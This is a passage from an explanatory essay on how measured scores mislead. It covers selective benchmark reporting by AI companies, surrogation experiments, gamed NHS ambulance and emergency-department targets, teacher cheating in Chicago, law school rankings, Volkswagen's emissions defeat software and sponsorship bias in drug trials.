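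If the 173 models on that leaderboard were equally good and had independent errors, the excess would be nearly 5 points. It is only 0.9, probably because most of the models are clearly weaker than the leaders and the strong ones tend to fail the same tasks. That is still larger than the median gain of 0.8 points across the 13 times the top score rose in 2025. The correction requires every model's result on every task, which a buyer cannot get if the losing variants stay private.

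As with the job applicants, picking the top scorer still makes sense when the variants differ in skill. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for dividing the winner's lead into skill and luck. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 1 point. On the 500-task test, the winner will lead the average variant by about 2.6 points, of which 0.9 comes from skill and 1.7 from luck. The company can remove the luck by running the winner once more on fresh tasks and publishing that score instead.

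### Two brochures

A seller with only one variant can still choose which benchmarks to report. Companies usually present a new AI model with results on specialised benchmarks that show its strengths. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that this lets them leave out benchmarks where the model did badly.

Suppose two companies sell equally good models, and both run the same 20 benchmarks. Luck decides each comparison, so each model wins ten on average. Each company prints only its wins in its brochure. Both brochures are accurate, yet each shows the company's own model beating its rival every time. If each benchmark has 500 tasks, both models solve about 90 per cent of them and the errors are independent, the average winning margin is 1.5 percentage points, which is enough to look respectable.

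The first company's model won on ten benchmarks out of 20, which is the expected result for two equal models and so is no evidence that its model is better. But the brochure omits the number of benchmarks the company ran. A reader who assumed it had run only those ten would see strong evidence, since a model wins ten out of ten against an equal rival only once in 1,024 tries.

Milgrom modelled a buyer who knows how many facts the salesman has but can take in only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. This selection does not deceive the buyer, because the buyer knows how many facts were left out.

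### How much to take off

A reader who knows k can subtract the excess in the table from the reported score, or a smaller amount if the variants all took the same test. If the company tried ten equal variants with independent errors, a reported score of 92 is corrected to about 90.

Readers rarely know k, but the excess grows so slowly with k that a rough guess is enough. Someone who guesses ten when k is 100 misjudges the excess by only 1.3 points. A reader who thinks one run and ten runs are equally likely could start by subtracting about 1 point, and should subtract more if the score is surprisingly high, since that is a sign of many attempts. If the variants are equally good, a seller would need many thousands of attempts to gain 5 points by luck on this test.

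A seller can gain much more from selective reporting when scores really differ between harnesses or benchmarks than when they differ only by luck. If a model's scores on ten benchmarks have a standard deviation of 10 points, its best score will be about 15 points above its average. A bigger test does not reduce this gap, so the reader needs to ask for the other nine results.

### What a seller has to lose

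Grossman assumed that the seller and buyer would never deal with each other again, but most companies hope to sell to the same customers next year. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models sellers who keep quality high because cheating would lose them the profits from future sales, which are priced above cost.

The same reasoning applies to published figures. Suppose a seller earns a profit of π a year for as long as buyers trust it. At an interest rate of r, that trust is worth π/r. A flattering figure brings in a one-off gain of g, but with probability d buyers discover the selection and leave for good. Honest reporting pays if

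g < d × π/r.

If a seller's profit of $10 million a year depends on being trusted, and the interest rate is 10 per cent, that trust is worth $100 million. Reporting a flattering figure that would bring in $20 million loses money on average if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent, and makes money if the chance is 5 per cent.

Selective reporting is hard to detect. Someone who reruns the test may well get the published number, because the number was true. Disappointed customers may not know whether to blame the figure, the product or their own staff. Dranove and Jin make a similar point about car owners, who can seldom tell why their brakes wore out early. They add that experience is of limited help with things people rarely buy. Reputation should therefore restrain a company that sells monthly subscriptions more than one that sells a hospital a system every ten years.

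Outside raters do not always solve the problem either. Dranove and Jin report that when sellers can shop among raters and publish the rating they like best, published ratings are biased even if each rater is unbiased. This is the best-of-k problem with raters in place of variants.

A seller can also stake money on a claim. Grossman's example is a lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning a case and $1,000 for losing it. A bad lawyer would find these terms much less attractive than a good one. An AI company could similarly charge for each problem its product solves, if both sides can agree on what counts as solved.

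### Ignoring every figure

Milgrom considered a buyer who ignores sellers' figures altogether, though he thought it unreasonable to expect this when a report is precise and anyone can check it. If the buyer never listens, the seller has no reason to report anything useful, and if the seller reports nothing useful, the buyer loses nothing by not listening. Neither can then do better by changing strategy alone.

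Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, show that selective reporting can benefit buyers as well as sellers when the seller learns what a customer cares about and chooses the information accordingly. For example, two results on contracts may help a law firm more than a table of 40 benchmarks.

It is also unclear how selectively AI companies report results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with ten on which they had not, and found no statistically significant evidence that companies tuned their models to benchmarks or reported scores strategically. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

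Buyers who ignore published figures can choose the worse product more often than those who use them. Suppose the true scores of competing products have a standard deviation of 5 points. Every seller exaggerates by the same amount, and the published figures also contain errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The shared exaggeration cancels out when a buyer compares two products. A buyer who picks the one with the higher figure gets the better product 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one who ignores the figures. If one seller exaggerates by 3.4 points more than the other and the buyer does not correct for it, the product with the higher figure is still the better one about 82 per cent of the time.

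The figures are less useful for choosing between close rivals. If true scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the model with the higher reported figure is the better one 69 per cent of the time, even when both sellers exaggerate equally. Xu and colleagues could not tell the top 13 models on SWE-bench Verified apart, and when they repeatedly resampled the tasks, each of the two leaders came first only about 30 per cent of the time.

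## Experiments on people who use measures

The economists' models leave out surrogation, and accounting researchers have run experiments to find out when it happens. It is hard to detect because a manager who tries to raise a score may simply want the bonus. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and tracks a survey score. One project would raise the score by five points. Another would raise it by three, but all the other evidence suggests that customers would like it more. A manager whose pay rises with the score might choose the first project while knowing that the second is better for customers. To demonstrate surrogation, an experimenter has to find people who choose the first project when they gain nothing from it, or when it costs them money.

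### Paying for one measure or several

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, coined the term "surrogation" and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. People were more inclined to treat a measure as if it were the strategy when their pay depended on that measure alone than when it depended on several measures of the same strategy. Some of the tendency remained when the researchers removed the incentive, and when they changed it so that maximising the measure carried a cost. Greed can't explain those two results, but it could explain part of the gap between one measure and several, since someone with several targets gains less from pushing any one of them.

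*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) shows how hard it is to separate the two. Akinyele recruited 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money, and asked them to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. They had to cut costs by choosing one of nine ways of treating the water. All nine met the official standard, but the cheaper ones could make the water worse, which might harm the very young, the very old and the sick. Half the participants received a flat $5 on top of their fee for taking part. The other half received 20 per cent of the plant's savings, in an experimental currency.

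The average choice was 4.56 under flat pay and 6.98 under the bonus, on a nine-option scale where higher numbers meant more surrogation. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. If the choices were roughly normally distributed, a random participant with the bonus would cut costs further than a random one without it about three times in four.

Akinyele interprets this as surrogation. The experiment is good evidence that pay changed participants' decisions but weak evidence that it changed their beliefs, because those with a bonus earned more by choosing a cheaper treatment. They may have understood the risk to the water and taken the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts the same choice from people who never confuse savings with good water.

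Akinyele also varied the culture of the imaginary city council. Some participants read that the council was rigid and wanted the largest saving regardless of warnings, and others read that it was flexible and would consider warnings. Participants noticed the difference, but their average choices were similar, at 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one. With only 40 people in each group, the experiment could not rule out a difference of about one and a half options, so it does not show that culture is unimportant.

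### A measure with no money attached

A buyer comparing AI products does not usually earn a bonus when a product's test score goes up, so the more relevant experiments are those that leave pay out. *Surrogation fundamentals* (Black, Meservy and colleagues, 2022) found that people surrogate on a measure merely because someone has given it to them, even when they know that it counts for no more than any other measure in deciding their pay. An earlier version of the work, titled *Surrogation*, also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

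Some of this behaviour may have a more innocent explanation. People who find a number in a short case may assume that the writer thinks it is important, and in an experiment they have little else to go on. Real managers make similar assumptions, often correctly, about the figures their superiors send them. The behaviour would then be a reasonable guess about what the boss wants, but it would still be a bad way to choose a product, because the seller picked the number.

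### Why the number is easier to think with

Choi and colleagues explain surrogation by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. When people face a hard question, they often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. For example, a manager asked whether customers are happy may instead answer whether the survey score went up. *Don’t Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), a management article by Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, lists three conditions for the switch. The goal must be fairly abstract, the measure must be concrete and conspicuous, and the person must accept the replacement, at least subconsciously.

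If this is right, surrogation should be worst when the goal is vague and do little harm when the measure fits the goal closely. Harris and Tayler give the example of a factory that wants high-quality ball bearings and checks that each is 10 millimetres wide to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. A production manager who mistakes that standard for quality will still make good ball bearings. But a manager who mistakes a low number of customer returns for quality might arrange for faulty goods to come back as "rework", which doesn't count as a return. "Intelligence" and "reasoning" are closer to vague goals, so claims about them should be especially prone to surrogation.

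Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2022), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, looked for the mechanism of surrogation by recording brain activity while people processed phrases describing measures and strategic objectives. The difference in activity between the two resembled the known difference between concrete and abstract words. More brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation.

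The first result fits the theory, though we would expect a phrase like "survey score" to look more concrete than "delight the customer" anyway. The second is a correlation. People who answer slowly may be more careful in general or may have found the case more interesting, so it is uncertain how much an instruction to take more time would help a manager.

In a rival account, the behaviour comes first and the belief follows. In a 2019 experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley, people whose pay depended on a measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, then came to believe that the measure had more influence on the real outcome. Bentley suggests that they were reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. The effect was stronger among people who especially like to be consistent. Letting people explain their decisions in words reduced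 both the distortion and the change in belief.

Both accounts could be true. Attribute substitution could affect anyone who reads a score, while Bentley's mechanism requires someone who has already acted on the score, such as a salesperson who has spent a year promoting it or an executive who has signed the contract and now has to defend it.

### What reduces it

The 2012 experiments showed that using several measures helps, probably because disagreement between them reminds people that none of them is the goal. This helps less if a seller picked all the measures, because a brochure that lists only the ten benchmarks on which the seller's product scored best will show no such disagreement.

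Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, tested whether people surrogate less when they have a part in selecting the strategy. People who chose the strategy did surrogate less, but the researchers were surprised to find no such benefit for people who deliberated about it without choosing it. This seems slightly at odds with the brain-imaging result, in which more mental effort went with less surrogation. The two results could be reconciled if timing matters, since discussing a goal beforehand may do little to help someone who looks at the measure later.

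Harris and Tayler recommend involving staff in forming strategy, citing Intermountain Healthcare, which Tayler advised. Most lower back pain goes away by itself within a few weeks, so Intermountain began tracking whether doctors waited at least four weeks before ordering scans or more invasive treatment. The danger was that doctors would start to think the aim was to make patients wait. Intermountain had physicians help design the strategy, attached no pay to the measure, and set the target at 80 per cent to remind everyone that some patients need treatment at once. An executive and a doctor there say this kind of involvement works, but they both helped run the programme. Intermountain also did several things together, so the case can't show which of them mattered.

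*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by the Australian researchers Linda Chang, Mandy Cheng and Kelly Wang, tested another remedy, a more flexible measurement system. Participants made decisions about product innovation in a two-by-two experiment that varied the system's flexibility and how fast the business environment was changing. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and the investments had opportunity costs, meaning that choosing one required giving up something else. The remedy therefore suits particular conditions, but these are common in buying AI, where products change every few months and money spent on one system is unavailable for another.

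### Outside the laboratory

These studies assign people to conditions at random, so they can show that a measure or a pay scheme caused a choice. But the choices take minutes, the firms are imaginary, and the participants are often students or online workers standing in for managers. The experiments don't show whether experienced buyers would know a measure's defects better than these participants do, or whether ten years of monthly dashboards would make them more likely to mistake the measure for the thing measured.

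Harris and Tayler's main real-world example is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The bank said its strategy was to build long-term relationships, and it tracked this by cross-selling, the number of products each customer had. Its chief executive's slogan was "Eight is great". After the scandal, credit card applications in the first quarter of 2017 were 42 per cent lower than a year earlier. Harris and Tayler blame the measurement system, arguing that without the count there could have been no quotas, bonuses or pressure.

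That shows the count was necessary for the fraud, but it does little to show that anyone mistook the count for a relationship. An employee who opens an account without the customer's consent is unlikely to believe that it has made the customer more loyal. Employees under investigation mostly cited pressure. Managers who tolerated ten low-quality accounts to get one good one evidently knew the difference too. If surrogation played a part, it was probably higher up, among people who saw the totals and never met the customers.

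In a field study of 27 executives and middle managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton found that senior management designed dashboards to get the people below them to surrogate, or treat the measures as the strategy. Operational managers thought this improved their performance. It might have, since a warehouse team may do better with a clear number than with a mission statement. But the study relied on perceived performance, and we would expect people who have confused the measure with the goal to think things were going well.

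There is even less evidence on people who judge companies from outside. Harris and Tayler suspect that investors surrogate when a share price tumbles because earnings missed a target by a penny, but they acknowledge that nobody has formally shown it. The price could also fall for a sensible reason, if investors think a company that could not find one more penny must be in trouble. Buyers of AI are in a similar position, so the same caution applies to claims that they surrogate.

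### Numbers as protection, and numbers as values

Some people rely on a number without confusing it with the thing it measures. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to strict calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. His central example is the United States Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. From the 1930s onwards, the Corps made its cost-benefit analysis more uniform and rule-bound as rival agencies and interests such as railways and electric utilities attacked it. French state engineers also calculated a great deal, but as members of a secure elite they could rely more on their own discretion.

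The experiments leave out this pressure because their participants do not have to defend a choice to a hostile committee. A hospital administrator may doubt the published accuracy figures and still buy the diagnostic system with the highest one, because that choice is easy to defend. Thinking harder about the goal would not change this decision. To choose differently, the administrator would need another way to justify the choice, such as a trial on the hospital's own patients. We can't tell from Porter's historical evidence how often this happens, but I see no reason to think it is rare, since large organisations make many purchases by committee.

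The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and ends up living by the simplified version. Nguyen's examples include people who take up exercise for their health and come to care about their step count. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* also uses step counts to explain surrogation, noting that they ignore nutrition, posture and mental health.

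The same walker could have either problem. A walker who surrogates still wants to be healthy but wrongly treats steps as health, so a bad blood test could change their mind. A walker whose values have been captured wants the steps themselves, so the blood test may not seem relevant. Nguyen objects partly because such people have let a distant institution decide what they care about, using a standard it designed for everyone and did not fit to anyone in particular. This would be a loss even if the measure were quite accurate.

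Surrogation experiments cannot test value capture, because the experimenter gives participants their goal at the start, so they have no long-held commitment to Sparky City's water. A proper test would have to follow people for years and ask what they want as well as what they choose. Value capture is a persuasive description of something many people recognise in themselves, but without such a study there is no good estimate of how common it is.

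### Too little suspicion of silence

The people in these experiments all had a measure to look at, but buyers must sometimes decide what to make of a missing one. In theory, sceptical buyers force sellers to reveal nearly everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then acted on what the sender did. Receivers earned more for judging the information accurately, and senders earned more when receivers judged it favourably.

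In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The senders' beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those beliefs. Jin and colleagues also asked receivers for their beliefs, which matched their actions. The receivers therefore thought too well of silent senders, rather than judging them correctly and failing to act on that judgment.

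This game gives cleaner evidence than most of the surrogation studies, because it has a correct answer and pays people for finding it. It bears directly on selection, the second of the four steps from score to claim. But the game is much simpler than a real purchase. Its receivers knew that the sender had the information, whereas a buyer often can't tell whether a company ran a test at all, so some trust in a company that reports nothing is reasonable.

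Jin and colleagues found the excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Receivers who repeatedly learn what silent senders were hiding may become more sceptical. Professional buyers have more experience than laboratory participants, but they may not have had this kind of feedback, because a company that leaves a bad score out of its brochure seldom discloses it later. Using the product does not reliably provide that feedback either, since even software developers can misjudge whether an AI tool has made them faster.

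## Records from hospitals, schools, rankings and drug trials

Participants in surrogation experiments run imaginary firms for a few minutes. Records from hospitals, schools and drug companies cover years, and the people in them had jobs, money or patients at stake. But nobody assigned these people to conditions at random, so investigators have had to find other ways to tell whether a better number meant a better service.

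### A jump at eight minutes

In 2001 the English health service began publishing a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust, the local body that runs one or more hospitals. It added ambulance trusts in 2002. The ratings combined about 50 targets, a few of which counted far more than the rest. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that twelve hospital trusts got no stars in the first year and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

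The main target for ambulances was to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Only three trusts managed this in the year to March 2001. Four years later, 26 out of 31 did.

After inspectors from the health regulator of the time found that one trust had been changing its response times after the event, they searched the records of all the others. They counted how many responses took each length of time. Traffic and distance vary, so the counts should tail off gradually, with no sudden change at eight minutes. In some trusts they rose sharply just before eight minutes and dropped sharply just after. To see whether chance could explain this, the inspectors fitted a line to the counts between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict how many calls should have taken between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the trusts with a marked jump,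 the actual number fell outside the range expected by chance. About a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand.

One trust's data had a spike at every minute because staff had rounded many of the times to the nearest minute. They did this because the recording system was so poor, which is careless but isn't gaming.

Bevan and Hamblin report that even the most dramatic corrections improved a trust's figure by at most 6 per cent, whereas performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Altered times therefore explain only part of the gain. It is harder to tell how much differences in classification and timing affected the figures. Each trust decided for itself which calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Trusts also started the clock at different points, and starting it late shortens every response time by a similar amount,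 so it leaves no spike.

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, so some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target. Others moved trolleys into hallways and called them beds to meet a separate target for finding patients a bed. Bevan and Hood compared the official figures with surveys of patients. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96 per cent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of the patients surveyed said this had happened to them.

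The most serious harm came from neglecting work that had no target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of unmeasured tasks.

### What patients gained

Despite these cases, comparisons with Scotland suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. Scotland had much the same health system but did not rate its hospitals publicly or dismiss managers over waiting times. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares how waits for non-emergency treatment changed in the two countries. It estimates that the English policy cut the number of people waiting a year or more by about 60 per cent, and those waiting over six months by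 about 20 per cent.

A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the average wait in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland. At the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds, the relative fall was 55 days. The estimates imply that more than half of each gap arose because waits got longer in Scotland. The comparison is still valid if English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, which supports that assumption. Much of what English patients gained was therefore avoiding longer waits.

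Propper and colleagues also looked for the damage that critics had predicted. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients than expected from the comparison with Scotland, with no sign that they treated fewer emergencies. Death rates did not rise. Each quarter, a hospital near the top of the range of pressure from the target admitted about 400 more patients than one near the bottom, but it also removed about 180 more from the waiting list and temporarily suspended about 70 more. Some of those removed may never have received hospital treatment, and the death rates cover only patients who did.

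The four-hour target for emergency departments applied throughout England, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began. Waits bunched heavily at four hours, so Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the rest of the distribution to estimate what waits would have looked like without the target. They calculated that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and cut their deaths within 30 days by 14 per cent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research organisation, estimated that this meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to that of treatments the health service routinely funds.

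Hospitals also gamed this target by admitting extra patients, apparently just to meet the time limit, and then spending almost nothing on them. This raised what the government paid for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Gruber and colleagues asked whether these admissions or the shorter waits had saved lives. The target's effect on waits varied with how ill patients were, while its effect on admissions varied with how crowded the hospital was. The effect on deaths varied with illness and not with crowding, so the shorter waits were probably responsible. The estimate assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to the rest. They were similar in their recorded characteristics, but doctors also notice things that aren't recorded.

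Ambulance times and emergency waits both bunched at the target. Some of the bunching at ambulance trusts came from altered records, while much of it in emergency departments came from faster treatment. A spike is good evidence that people are responding to a target, but finding out how they are responding takes further investigation.

Bevan, who did much to document the gaming, has also defended the policy, and answered no to the question in the title of a *British Medical Journal* article, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009). The ambulance records support this view, though the ratings evidently changed what trusts did for worse as well as for better. Wales had the same eight-minute target without the star ratings, and when its service kept missing 75 per cent, the government lowered the requirement to 65 per cent and then 60 per cent. Within England,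 response times hardly improved for less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target in the ratings.

Bevan and Hamblin think the threat to reputations was the main reason. They cite an experiment in Wisconsin in which some hospitals received no report on their quality of care, some received a private report, and some had their results published. The hospitals whose results were published made the greatest efforts to improve, although publication had no effect on where patients went.

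The targets probably also helped because long waits can do harm. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) used this argument against a plan to abolish the four-hour target. The ambulance target matched patients' needs less well, since any approved first responder could stop the clock, even if the patient needed something else. Reviewers later proposed a seven-minute target under which the clock would stop only when the right vehicle arrived (Public Finance, *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*).

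### Altered answer sheets

Chicago's public school system began holding back pupils with low test scores and putting low-scoring schools on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, the economists Jacob and Levitt tried to measure how many teachers or administrators responded by cheating. They had no confessions, so they looked for two signs that rarely occur together when no one has cheated.

One sign of cheating by teachers was an unusual rise in scores followed by a poor year. Pupils who have learned something tend to keep most of it, but a boost from cheating disappears when they move to an honest teacher. The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of correct answers on many sheets. The class may also do badly on the easy questions and well on the hard ones, which is unlikely to result from studying.

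Either sign can appear without cheating, since a good teacher can produce a large rise in scores and pupils who learned the same lesson may make the same mistakes. But suppose the two signs are unrelated in honest classrooms, and an investigator lists the most suspicious 5 per cent of 1,000 classrooms on each sign. If every classroom is honest, only two or three of the 50 on each list should appear on both. If 30 do, there was probably cheating in most of them.

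Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because their method misses subtler help, such as giving students a few extra minutes. Cheating increased with the stakes, most sharply in the lowest-performing classrooms, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*.

In 2002 the head of the school system invited Jacob and Levitt to help test the method. The schools retested a selection of classrooms, and officials took charge of the answer sheets. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms the method had flagged, but held up in those with large gains and ordinary answers. The system fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals, according to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon. The retest also cleared the teachers whose pupils had really improved. A rule that treated every large gain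 as suspect would not have cleared them.

### Law schools and their ranking

People can also raise a number without breaking any rule. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, admissions officers and other staff at American law schools for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranked the schools by a formula that included students' admission-test scores, graduates' employment, spending and reputation. Schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the formula ignored at the time, and some temporarily hired their own graduates so that they would count as employed. Careers staff had less time to advise students because they were tracking down graduates for the employment figures.

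The ranking also influenced reputation, one of the things it measured. Part of the score came from asking academics and lawyers to rate schools, including many they knew little about. Espeland and Sauder argued that these raters relied partly on earlier rankings. A school that dropped a few places for a trivial reason could then lose reputation, which would keep its rank low the following year.

Interviews are a good way to study this kind of displacement because reorganising an admissions office doesn't produce a spike in the data. They are weaker evidence about causes, because nearly every law school faced the same formula, so there was no comparison group like Scotland. Staff who resent a ranking may also blame it for changes their school would have made anyway.

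### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a set pattern of speeds. The software detected this procedure from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and then ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

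Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the laboratory readings were accurate and anyone could reproduce them. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. The organisation that commissioned the tests had expected American diesels to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen spent over a year blaming technical faults before admitting what it had done.

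In terms of the four steps from score to claim, the readings failed at the last one, whether a result carries over to use.

### Who paid for the trial

A drug company, like a company that sells AI, pays for tests of its own product, chooses what to compare it with, and helps decide which results to publish. Researchers have studied the consequences in medicine for decades.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined many studies of sponsorship and found that industry-funded research was 27 per cent more likely than other research to report favourable results for a drug or device. If 60 out of 100 independent studies were favourable, about 76 out of 100 industry studies would be. Poor methods did not explain the gap, because industry trials were as good as others at assigning patients to treatments at random and better at keeping people unaware of who was getting which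 treatment. The gap may instead arise because companies pay for trials of better drugs or compare their drugs with weaker ones.

Trials that compare two rival drugs directly make the first explanation less plausible. The psychiatrist Stephan Heres and co-authors (2006) collected 42 reports comparing newer antipsychotic drugs, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies. In 90 per cent of the sponsored studies, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. The paper's title says that olanzapine beats risperidone, risperidone beats quetiapine, and quetiapine beats olanzapine, which cannot all be true. Heres and co-authors described several ways a trial can be biased towards a drug, such as giving the rival at an unsuitable dose, choosing favourable patients, and stressing the better results in the summary.

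Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, measured the effect more precisely by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by its maker, Wyeth, and in one of the three trials with other funding.

The same comparison works for a drug and a placebo. In trials involving paroxetine's maker, an average of 47 per cent of patients responded to the drug and 31 per cent to the placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a lead of 2 points. The 14-point difference between these leads is the estimated effect of sponsorship for that pair.

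Oostrom applied this reasoning to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug outperformed the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship by the drug's maker increased that lead by 0.17 standard deviations, or about half, and made the drug 28 percentage points more likely to come first in its trial.

Most of the sponsorship effect probably came from trials going unpublished. For sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 3 points for unsponsored drugs. Oostrom also had 77 unpublished trials. If four trials were run for every one in the sample, and the missing ones resemble those 77, publication bias explains about 90 per cent of the effect. If only the unpublished trials represent four each, it explains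 about half.

Dose size, trial length and patient type explained only 4 per cent on the best estimate, but the range of uncertainty runs up to 45 per cent, so design could still matter a good deal. The low estimate seems to contradict Heres and co-authors, who emphasised these choices, but the two papers measured different things. Oostrom used the same standard outcome for every trial, which removes the advantage a company gets from stressing its best result, whereas Heres and co-authors judged the overall result as each report presented it.

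The practical harm depends on how readers respond. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors already discount company-funded trials. If doctors discounted these trials by the right amount, sponsorship would not change what they prescribe.

### Registering trials in advance

Preregistration is a remedy for selective reporting. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before enrolling patients, usually stating the outcome they will measure. Anyone can then see which trials never reported results and whether the published outcome was the planned one. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require registration for publication.

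Oostrom estimated how much sponsorship added to a drug's reported effectiveness in different groups of published trials:

| Trials | Effect of sponsorship, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | 0.17 |
| Antidepressants only | 0.22 |
| Antipsychotics only | 0.09 |
| Published by 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not preregistered | 0.19 |
| Preregistered | 0.00 |

The estimate for antipsychotics alone is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

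The drop after 2005 is encouraging, but other things also changed in that period. A 2007 American law, for example, required many trials to report their results. Only 12 per cent of the sample was preregistered, and the difference between registered and unregistered trials is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Companies that register their trials may also be more careful in other ways.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, used an approach much like the ambulance inspectors' to examine drug trials that sponsors had added to the largest public register, but not in advance. The number of results jumped at the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some researchers adjusted or withheld results that fell just short.

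A register shows that a result is missing but not what it was. Oostrom's sample contained results for only 23 per cent of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Oostrom reports that fewer than half of trials complied with the 2007 law and that the authorities had never fined anyone. Even so, readers are better off knowing that about three quarters of the results are missing.

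Registration would need changes to work for AI. A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, and nobody can rehearse it on the same patients. Running a model on a public benchmark costs far less, so a company could try several versions privately, find one that does well, and then register a test of that version. Registration would help much more if the company could not see the test's questions until it had named the model and the harness.

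### Cases nobody noticed

The cases on record are only those that somebody detected, often by luck. Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in the English system, where trusts supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings and nobody checked it systematically. National auditors found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, but five of those cases emerged only after pressure from outsiders. Studies that looked for gaming found it in between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations. This range reflects how hard people looked, and at what, as much as how common gaming was.

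Exposure did not always stop ambulance services from altering response times. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's service as one of the worst offenders, but up to three years later its control-room staff were still changing times, including nearly 600 for category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

The statistical methods are best at catching careless people. A trust that turned 8:20 into a random time between six and eight minutes would leave a much smaller spike than one that always wrote 7:59. A teacher who altered different answers on each sheet would leave no identical blocks. Once such a method becomes known, people can adapt to avoid detection.

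Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A later inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths among doctors' patients, which would have identified Shipman in 1988 if applied to the historical data. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so he would probably have kept below any threshold he knew about. The old data were informative partly because he had not expected anyone to use them this way. Bevan and Hood therefore recommend unannounced visits and some randomness in what inspectors check, so that people cannot prepare.

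## Experiments on AI models: over-optimisation, leaked tests and fresh copies of old tests

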